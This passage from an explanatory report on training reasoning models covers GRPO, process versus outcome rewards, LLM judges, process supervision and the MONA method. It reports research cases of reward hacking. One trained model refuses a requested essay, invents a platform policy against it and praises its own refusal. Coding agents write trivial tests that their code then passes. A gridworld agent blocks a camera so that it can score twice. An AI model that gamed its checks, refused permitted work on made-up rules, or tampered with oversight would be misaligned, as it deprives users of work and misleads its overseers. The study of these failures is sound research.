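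The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares a model's attempts at the same problem. The model writes $G$ solutions, which receive the rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. The advantage of solution $i$ is its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

DeepSeek used 16 solutions per problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The same calculation for other groups gives:

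| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right solution | Advantage of each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success on a hard problem produces a large update to the model, and so does a rare failure on an easy one. If every attempt at a problem gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from those attempts.

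Training then adjusts the model to increase

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\Big) - \beta D$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of solution $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Once a good solution's ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$, raising it further doesn't increase the objective, which limits how far one batch can move the model. $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting.

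An older method, PPO, uses a second model of similar size to predict the reward from each position in a solution. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second model, but it also doesn't estimate which part of a solution mattered.

R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million solutions, in 10,400 updates of 512 solutions each. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and taking a majority vote among its answers raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. Its reasoning traces grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although it received no specific reward for either.

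Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek deliberately gave R1-Zero no human solutions to imitate after pretraining. They suspected that imitating people would keep the model from finding better ways to reason, and they point out that written solutions often omit reflection and checking. But the pretraining text already contained a great deal of human reasoning, including mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included answers by OpenAI's models. The researchers think this exposure allowed the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can do without process demonstrations after pretraining, but it remains unclear how much R1-Zero depended on the process data in its pretraining text.

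### What demonstrations added to R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first had the model imitate a few thousand examples of reasoning in a more conversational style. It then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, followed by a broader round of imitation and reinforcement learning.

| Test | R1-Zero | After first imitation | After reasoning rewards | Final R1 |
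|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| General requests (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

The demonstrations improved how the model handled requests but made it worse at mathematics. The researchers attribute this decline to the small number of examples. Rewarding correct answers recovered much of the loss. The final model was slightly better than R1-Zero on the AIME and 9.3 points worse on the Chinese olympiad, so the extra stages mainly made it more useful and readable.

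### Why DeepSeek avoided step scores

Early in the project, DeepSeek tried process reward models and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps how research projects developed, gives the reasons. In general reasoning, steps are hard to define, and judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs repeated retraining. DeepSeek also dropped a search method that explored solutions token by token, partly because the model needed to guide the search was too hard to train.

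Only process feedback requires defining and judging steps, which is difficult, but reward hacking and retraining are problems for any learned scorer. Guo and colleagues avoided learned outcome reward models on reasoning problems because of those last two problems. R1's success therefore supports using exact checks instead of learned scorers more than it supports rewarding outcomes instead of steps.

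DeepSeek did use a rule to reward one property of the trace. To stop R1 from mixing languages, it rewarded the proportion of words in the target language. This made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered the model's scores.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so two mistakes can't cancel out the way they did in the problem about Sam's bread. A developer can therefore reward a model for accepted proofs without paying anyone to label steps or write example proofs. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about.

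In November 2026 this kind of check settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could check by reading. Lean's community certified it the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

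No expert could have shown the model this proof, because no proof was known. This is the strongest reason to think that a shortage of expert process data need not stop progress when a machine can check the result.

However, an expert did take part. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Lean also checks a proof the same way whether the system that wrote it learned from rewards, demonstrations or both, so we can't tell from the proof's form how Anthropic trained the model.

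### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check directly. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that checking the final answer is a poor substitute for checking such a proof. Models rewarded for final answers had come close to perfect scores in competitions like the AIME, but they still often wrote invalid proofs and declared them correct. Many theorems also have no final answer to check.

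The researchers therefore trained a verifier to grade proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof scored 0. The verifier had to list a proof's faults and give a score $s'$, and its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ was the experts' score.

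The original problem returned, because a verifier could invent a fault in a bad proof and still earn full reward for giving the right score. So mathematicians also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades. When they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, the average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

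The model that wrote the proofs also had to grade them. The proof counted for 76 per cent of the model's reward and the self-assessment for 24 per cent. The table shows the maximum reward in each case.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
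| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model gets some reward for admitting that its proof failed, but none for claiming that a failed proof succeeded. Its best strategy is to find and fix the faults before submitting the proof.

As the proofs improved, people needed more time to find the remaining errors. In the last two rounds, the researchers replaced the human graders with many runs of the verifier and accepted a criticism only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed these proofs, so the results don't rely on the verifier's grading. The search for the proofs took a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 reviews of each proof and running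 for up to 16 rounds of revision.

In a written proof, the steps are the result, so this training falls between outcome and process feedback. The model receives one score for the whole proof, but the verifier has to evaluate the reasoning to assign that score. Mathematicians still had to provide scores and criticism, but they didn't have to write proofs for the model to imitate.

### Long tasks with one reward at the end

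Even a reliable check on the result may give too little information about a long attempt. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Karpathy told Patel that learning from a final reward is like "sucking supervision through a straw".

*ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo et al., 2026) describes an agent that has to remove a song from every playlist. The agent has seen the song in two playlists, but it records only one of them and deletes the song from there. That turn makes progress but ignores the second playlist, which the agent already knew about. GRPO gives the turn the same advantage as every other turn in the attempt, or none if all eight attempts in the group get the same reward.

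ProCAP asks a language model to judge each turn on progress, use of known information, and compliance with the task. Progress gets a value $p$ of +0.5, 0 or −0.6. Use of information gets a value $a$ of +0.3, 0 or −0.6. The method then combines the best and worst of the two:

$$u = \max(p, a, 0) + \min(p, a, 0)$$

The playlist turn gets 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. A turn that is good in both respects gets 0.5 instead of 0.8, so the agent isn't rewarded twice for closely related behaviour. Compliance caps the credit, so a turn that breaks a core requirement can't get more than −0.9, however much progress it makes. Separate programs detect errors and repeated failures, which also limit the credit. Training adds the result to the ordinary outcome advantage, so the agent can learn even from a group in which every attempt failed.

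Averaged over three sets of agent tasks, the process reward ProCAP beat outcome rewards by 4.1 points with a four-billion-parameter model and by 9.9 points with a nine-billion-parameter one. It beat the best competing process reward by 5.9 and 5.4 points, respectively. With the smaller model, the best competing process reward therefore did 1.8 points worse than outcome rewards alone. Step scores can help on long tasks, but they can also do harm if they are poorly designed.

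Agents can also score themselves. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. A positive assessment adds 0.1 to the reward and a negative one subtracts 0.1. With a four-billion-parameter model, average success in three simulated environments was 72.6 per cent with outcome rewards alone. It rose to 77.1 per cent when the agent wrote assessments that did not affect the reward, and to 80.0 per cent when they did. More than half of the gain therefore came from writing the assessments. The researchers phased in the extra reward after a warm-up period and phased it out before training ended, because an agent that continues to be rewarded for its own opinion may drift from the real goal.

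A judge's score for a turn is also only a guess about what the turn contributed. Zhang shows that it may not be possible to tell from a written log even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions based on a condition that the log doesn't record, and always succeeds. The log has no record of what the other action would have done under the same condition. To find out, a developer would have to restore the exact situation and try both actions.

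### Questions without a cheap check

A developer can't reward a forecast about 2040 by its outcome until 2040. Even then, one result provides little information, because events that a good forecaster rates at 70 per cent should not happen three times in ten. Suppose one forecaster's 70 per cent predictions come true 70 per cent of the time and another's only 60 per cent. That gap reaches two standard errors only after about 84 resolved predictions. A developer can train a model on questions that resolve within weeks, but skill at those may not carry over to questions about the next decade.

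The effects of a policy may appear sooner, but nobody observes what would have happened without it. Strategy has the same problem, with fewer cases to learn from. Patel gives the example of a founder who finds out after ten years whether her business succeeded. By then she has learned a great deal, much of it from things other than that result. In philosophy and other conceptual research, experts disagree about which answers are right and sometimes about what would count as evidence. A teacher's grade could be the reward for a philosophy essay, but it would train the model to write what that teacher already knows how to appreciate.

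Training on checkable tasks might also improve a model's work on questions without checkable answers, but the evidence from early reasoning models is mixed. OpenAI reported that o1 improved on law-school admission tests and that extra reasoning didn't help with personal writing or editing. In R1's training, the stage that rewarded reasoning raised AIME accuracy by 15 points, while the score for general requests fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

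DeepSeek used learned reward models for general requests but limited their use. It trained one of them on 66,000 pairs of answers. It applied the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because training with them for longer led to reward hacking. Guo and colleagues name writing as a task for which it is hard to build a dependable reward.

### Rubrics and judges as substitutes

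When there is no answer key, developers often use a language model as the judge, sometimes with a rubric. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such judges remain when a model trains on their scores. The researchers had a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, score answers to general requests from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict these scores. They then trained other models on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 updates and had gpt-oss-120b score the resulting models' answers. If the smaller judge's scores rise while gpt-oss-120b's fall, the model has learned to exploit its judge.

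This happened with every judge that gave a score without reasoning first. Using a larger judge only delayed it. When a judge had learned to reason like the referee, the referee's scores rose along with the judge's, which looked like success.

When asked for a 350-word essay on which habits to change to be successful, the trained eight-billion-parameter model refused, made up a platform policy against writing essays, and added a note praising its refusal. It used the same strategy in all 100 answers that the researchers inspected. The referee still rated these answers highly after the researchers added warnings to its instructions. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1. As the judge of a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave the small model 89.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model, 85.2 per cent.

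Rubrics didn't prevent exploitation either. The table compares several judges by their agreement with the referee, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with referee | Referee's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fall |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fall |
| 8 billion, reasoning, rewarded for matching scores | 86.0 | Fall |
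| 8 billion, reasoning, also imitated the referee's traces | 89.3 | Rise |
| 4 billion, reasoning, also imitated the referee's traces | 85.9 | Rise |

The judge with rubrics agreed with the referee more than any other judge in the table, but the models trained on it still learned to exploit it. Agreement on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will perform in training. That performance depended on whether the judge had imitated the referee's reasoning traces. This may be because a judge trained to reason like the referee also picks up its blind spots, so the same tricks fool both.

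The referee wrote the rubrics in this experiment, so it doesn't test rubrics written by experts. The judges and models were also small, and stronger judges may be harder to fool. DeepSeekMath-V2 also used a learned judge and a rubric, and mathematicians confirmed its proofs. It may have worked mainly because of its task. One reader can point to a false step in a proof and another can confirm it, but there is no comparable test of whether an essay is good. Shao and colleagues also kept retraining their verifier as the proofs improved.

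### Judging research by its output or its process

When nobody can test a conclusion directly, it may still help to know how the researcher reached it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* distinguishes evaluating research by its output from evaluating it by the process that produced it. He considers conceptual research harder to evaluate than empirical research, because it can rely less on experiments and formal checks.

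This distinction differs from the one between outcome and process feedback. Someone who checks each step of a written argument is still evaluating an output, just as Lean does when it checks a proof. To evaluate the process, a reader needs information that the finished document may leave out, such as which objections the author considered, what they tried and abandoned, and whether they would have published the opposite result. Two reports might recommend the same policy in identical words, even though one author chose it after comparing several options and the other started from it and looked for support. The first report deserves more trust.

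A developer who wanted to reward good research processes would need people who can recognise them and records detailed enough to judge. A model could also game the reward by learning to describe objections it had never seriously considered.

### When outcome rewards suffice

The check has to be reliable even when a model is searching for weaknesses in it. Answer keys and proof assistants largely meet this standard, but the judges in the 2026 experiment did not. The check also has to be quick. DeepSeek could test the code R1 wrote for software-engineering tasks, but the tests took so long that the company did little large-scale reinforcement learning on those tasks. Guo and colleagues report that R1 did not greatly improve on the company's earlier model there.

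The model must also succeed some of the time. R1-Zero started with a 15.6 per cent success rate on the AIME. At that rate, about 93 per cent of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. If the rate is one in a thousand, only 1.6 per cent do, and the remaining groups provide no signal. In that case, a developer can start with easier problems or show the model a demonstration.

Rewarding outcomes is enough only if good results seldom come from bad reasoning, or if the result is all that anyone needs. A working program may be useful even if its author reasoned badly, but an unsound proof of a true theorem is worth little. The attempts must also be short enough, or easy enough to repeat, that the useful steps can be distinguished from the rest. If an agent takes 64 turns and seldom succeeds, a developer may benefit from scoring the steps even with a perfect check on the result.

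## Is training on process safer?

Training on process can remove one incentive to cheat, but only if the developer scores the steps and also stops later results from counting as credit for earlier steps. Withholding that credit may make the system less capable. The most direct experiments are small, and the researchers chose tasks on which they expected ordinary training to go wrong.

### Ought's argument

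In its 2022 essay Ought gave two reasons for supervising process. One concerns usefulness:

1. Some of the work people most need help with, such as forecasts decades ahead, AI policy and research on AI safety, yields outcome data at great expense or not at all.
2. People can break much of this work into short tasks that make sense on their own.
3. They can demonstrate or judge the short tasks without waiting for the final outcome.
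4. So supervising process allows developers to train AI for work that outcome feedback can't reach.

The other concerns safety:

1. Any outcome a developer can measure is a stand-in for what people want, and some things that score well only seem good.
2. Training on outcomes reinforces whatever raises the score.
3. For a capable enough system, the easiest way to raise the score will sometimes be to tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions.
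4. If people choose each part of a system because they understand why it does its own job well, no part gains from tampering with the final score.
5. So supervising process is safer.

One of Ought's examples is an AI that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. The outcome-based version trains on business returns and learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. The process-based version imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor who examines them with other AI tools before the results are known. A mixed version also imitates such decisions, but when several look equally good, it uses an opaque predictor of long-term results to choose between them.

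Suppose the adviser finds that delaying repairs raises this year's profit, and recommends it. Training on this year's returns would reinforce that advice before any machine broke down. A supervisor who reviews the advice before it is followed can object, but only if she thinks to ask about the repairs. Process-based training therefore depends on her judgement rather than on the accounts.

The adviser also learns from process demonstrations. Rewarding it for the supervisor's approval would be process feedback, and would give it an incentive to find whatever impresses her. Ought recommends both demonstrations and feedback for the short tasks, and its safety argument doesn't distinguish between the two.

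The hardest premise to accept is that people can break the work into short tasks. Ought itself calls breaking work down the fundamental problem in building process-based systems. Its example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reader defines the benefit she wants, searches for studies, checks each one for a similar population, a randomised design and a low risk of bias, discards those that fail and summarises the rest. If none are left, she relaxes the question and starts again. Medicine has agreed methods for such reviews, but nobody has a comparable list of steps for deciding which research question to pursue.

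Ought also concedes that a system trained end to end on one measure will almost always do better on that measure. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, which end-to-end training replaced. A commenter on the forum version of Ought's essay doubted that the people maintaining a process-based system would resist the pressure to make the same switch. The commenter thought cost was a better defence, since many robots could share one general vision network instead of each needing its own end-to-end training.

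### Approval before the result

Ought credits most of its ideas to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, of the 2022 school arithmetic experiment. In 2014 Christiano had proposed "approval-directed agents". Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

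$$\text{goal-directed:}\quad a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[\text{value of the results of } a]$$

$$\text{approval-directed:}\quad a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[\text{overseer's rating of } a]$$

The two rules agree if the overseer foresees the results as well as the agent does, but they differ when the agent knows something the overseer doesn't. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can accept the design and see whether it works, which means judging it by its outcome again, or they can refuse such designs and give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

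### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, examined a version of the idea that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had explained to him. In this version, the AI thinks for a while, prints a proposed next step, then thinks again. People audit a random sample of the proposals before anyone carries them out. Each audit adjusts only the thinking the AI did since its previous step.

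Byrnes accepts that process-based feedback solves one problem. Under outcome-based feedback, a system might improve its results by doing something slightly harmful that nobody notices, such as gaining influence by manipulation. Training would then reinforce the behaviour, and the system would do it more often and more skilfully. This can't happen if training never uses real-world results.

But the audits cover only the steps the AI prints out. Each step is itself the outcome of unsupervised thinking, and the AI might think for five hours before proposing a single email. To make good proposals, it has to plan, set itself subgoals and predict what the auditor will like. Auditors care about where a step will lead, so predicting their judgments well requires predicting the future too. Byrnes expects such a system to develop some preferences about that future. The audits won't remove these preferences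 as long as the preferences help the system make proposals that auditors like. In an unfamiliar situation, the preferences could conflict with what the auditors want, and a correction might come too late.

His other objection is that the system would be much less capable. He gives three cases:

- An AI designing an aircraft proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but to pick it out from a thousand similar ones the auditor would have to know the project almost as well as the AI does.
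- An AI working on laser sensors reports that it is unsure about a safety rule and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether it really is unsure, so training rewards requests for information that look useful to the auditor, whether or not they would help the AI.
- In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An auditor who judged moves in advance would probably have rejected it.

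Byrnes thinks the loss could be so great that such a system couldn't do anything significant. He is assuming a future AI that learns mainly by reinforcement learning, somewhat as a human brain does, and he warns that his estimate may not apply to language models.

### Replies to Byrnes

In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky responds to the objection about hidden thinking. He hopes there is a chance that a system won't develop unintended behaviour if training never specifically reinforces it, but he doesn't claim that the audits rule out dangerous planning. His position is much weaker than Ought's description of process supervision as "safety by construction", but it is easier to defend.

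On capability, defenders reply that recognising a good plan is usually easier than producing one. A supervisor can approve a plan she could never have written, so her own planning ability doesn't limit the AI's. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, researchers at Google DeepMind, add that she can ask the AI to explain its proposal, or commission thousands of hours of research into the likely consequences. That would help with the aircraft bolts, but Byrnes's point was that an audit this thorough comes close to redoing the project.

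Shah also argues that a supervisor's mistakes needn't accumulate. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table and the supervisor carelessly approves a click on "Menu". She can see what has happened so far, so she should next approve going back and then clicking "Book". The agent wastes some clicks but gets the table. This works for steps that the agent can undo and whose effects appear at once, which isn't true of most of the long-term decisions Ought had in mind.

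None of these replies would prevent the loss of Move 37. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that loss and think it is worthwhile for AI far more capable than people, because nobody could tell a brilliant plan they didn't understand from a harmful one. The replies also don't settle the case of the laser standard, because an AI's explanation is not evidence that it is really unsure.

### Did process supervision come free in mathematics?

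Lightman and colleagues, by contrast, reported that their process reward model chose correct answers more often than their outcome reward model did. Researchers call the performance lost by making a system safer an alignment tax, and the paper concluded that process supervision has a negative one. If that were true in general, developers would adopt process supervision out of self-interest.

The result is sound for the comparison they made, but it barely addresses Byrnes's objection. Their labellers could follow each step of a competition problem and knew the correct final answer. Byrnes expects losses when a supervisor wouldn't recognise the best step, which rarely happens in school competition mathematics. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, so it couldn't show what a model loses when it trains without feedback from results. The comparison also leaves out the price of the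 human labels.

In the later reinforcement learning experiments, most of the better results with step rewards also relied on a reward for the final answer. The safety argument doesn't apply to those combinations, because the reward for the final answer still influences every step. Lightman and colleagues acknowledged they didn't know how far their finding would extend beyond mathematics.

### MONA: one step at a time

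Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned Christiano's idea into a training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) and tested it. One of the researchers confirmed to Byrnes that MONA is the same idea he had written about.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, neither of which would be enough alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for step $i$ includes the rewards for every later step:

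$$\text{ordinary:}\quad r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of distant rewards. MONA drops all the later terms and adds an approval score:

$$\text{MONA:}\quad r^I_i + r^A_i$$

The immediate reward is $r^I_i$. The approval $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate, without seeing the step's results, of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer. An early step that sets up a later hack gets no extra reward unless the overseer approves of it.

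This separates two choices that the term "process supervision" often groups together: whether to score every step, and whether to let later scores count towards earlier steps. Most of the reinforcement learning methods in the previous sections do both. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this encourages a process that looks good and also achieves a high final reward, so the incentive for multi-step hacks remains.

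The approval also mustn't come from observed results. That excludes rollout labels, which depend on final answers, and with them much of the automated step scoring that makes process feedback affordable. Farquhar and colleagues arrange the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well she could finish the task from there | Rejects plans she couldn't carry out herself |
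| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | May overrate steps that merely look useful |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task herself and looks at the result | The agent may steer her into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning |
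| Lets the agent finish in the real world | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases. In a business, it would mean that a manager judges whether a proposal is likely to help, even if she couldn't carry it out herself.

### Writing tests and then code

In one of the experiments, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for each simple programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. David Lindner, one of the researchers, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that this simulates a developer who cannot reliably tell whether the code is correct and depends on the AI for part of the evaluation.

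A second copy of Gemini scored the tests. A test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The score did not depend on how well the tests covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. This reward counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests.

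The invented figures below show why the two methods lead to different tests. They leave out the length penalty and set $\gamma$ to 1.

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial but correct | 0.1 | 1.0 | **1.1** | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA gives trivial and thorough tests the same credit here, since the scorer doesn't measure thoroughness, so the model has no incentive to become less thorough than it was at the start.

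Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at these problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They ran both methods ten times each, with the same rewards.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code called Python's sorting function. The length penalty of 0.002 per character probably made the cheating worse, because "return A" is eight characters shorter than "return sorted(A)" and so reduces the penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

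The ordinary agent earned more reward, but the MONA agent did better on a separate set of good tests that neither agent wrote. The paper presents these scores as learning curves, without headline percentages. Both agents tried the cheating strategy during training, so the MONA agent didn't do better just because it never found that strategy.

The MONA agent sometimes cheated within a single step by writing code that listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. MONA does nothing to prevent this, but in the experiment the length penalty meant that cheating this way didn't increase the agent's reward.

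### Blocking a camera

Another experiment uses a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the round when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. If it first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole. If the intended solution took 6 moves and this hack took 15, the agent would earn 0.94 points for the intended solution and 1.85 for the hack.

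For the approval score, the researchers worked out the best policy for an agent that wants only one box in the hole, then calculated how well that policy would do from every position. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the following rates from the data that the researchers released for a neural-network version:

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
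| Pushes in one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

MONA also corrected an agent that began by cheating every time. That agent already knew how to cheat, so MONA can't have worked merely by making it less likely to discover cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues then let the agent count rewards further into the future. The further it looked, the more often it blocked the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors they found a range of distances that gave good performance without cheating. This safe range was longer when blocking the camera took several boxes. A developer with a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes and would have to guess cautiously.

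The 99.9 per cent result depends on an overseer with perfect knowledge of the right policy. Heath replaced this overseer with a simple learned one, which estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour minus the probability that it belonged to the hack. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent with so little training fails at most things, including cheating, so neither figure fairly measures a learned overseer.

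### How much performance does MONA give up?

In both experiments, MONA earned less of the reward that the developer measured but did better at the task. The lower reward follows almost by definition, because MONA doesn't try to maximise the total reward. The better performance depends on the researchers' choice of tasks, each of which had a hack that earned more reward than honest work. When the measure is reliable, as in Go, ignoring later results only hurts performance.

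Nobody in this literature has measured that cost for language models on ordinary tasks. When a reader asked for such a test in the forum discussion of *MONA*, the researchers replied that they would like to see one too. They said that when the project began, they had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models, and that the core team had since moved on.

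They do have a theoretical answer to the worry that an agent under human approval can only equal its supervisor. Suppose the approval for each step is exactly how well an expert would do if she took over afterwards. The agent then picks the best next step on that assumption, and does so again at every step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that from any position $s$ its expected total reward is at least the expert's:

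$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_{\text{expert}}(s)$$

An agent that imitated the expert perfectly would only perform as well as she does. The proof requires exact predictions of the expert's results from every position, including ones she has never been in, and no real overseer could make those predictions.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on then-current systems, because the harm from reward hacking was still limited and developers could usually detect and correct it. They meant it for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They don't guarantee safety even for those systems, because a series of steps that each look best to the overseer might still result in reward hacking, and an agent might pursue goals that differ from its reward.

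Byrnes's objection about hidden thinking also applies to MONA. The researchers advise making each step small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it, but they admit that this could severely restrict a very capable system. Inspecting the thinking inside a step may help, but rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

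### Training on reasons

A developer can also use process data to teach a model why some behaviour is right, by showing it examples of reasoning instead of scoring its steps. The developer hopes the model will then behave well in situations the training didn't cover.

In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI gave a reasoning model the company's written safety rules and had it work out how to apply them to various requests. They kept the good examples, removed the rules from the prompts, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning and the answers. They then used reinforcement learning, with a judge that had access to the rules. The trained model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, and it also improved on kinds of request missing from its training, such as harmful requests in code or in other languages. The model wrote the reasoning,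 so the process data were synthetic. The new requests were disguised versions of familiar ones, so this was a fairly mild test of whether a model can apply its reasoning to unfamiliar cases.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported a harder test in "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026). They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how the models themselves behaved in fictional dilemmas. Misbehaviour on one such test fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

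That last comparison is the best evidence here that training on reasons generalises better than training on examples of the right behaviour. But it doesn't show that the reasons alone made the difference. The advice, documents and stories cover more varied situations than a set of cases resembling one test, and variety by itself often helps a model generalise. The stories are also partly examples of behaviour.

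In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement from a statement of research priorities, and no experiment comparing kinds of training accompanies it, so it doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues. But it came from the same company seven months after their results, and it suggests that Anthropic had not yet found a reliable way to make good behaviour carry over to other contexts.

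## Why do experts leave so little record of how they think?

Experts leave little record of their thinking because they often can't describe it fully, publishing customs favour results over the search that led to them, and their colleagues could usually manage without a record. Each cause has a different remedy. A chemist who never wrote up a failed experiment can still describe it if somebody pays her to, but a surgeon who no longer notices making a decision will need help to recall it.

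### Knowing more than one can say

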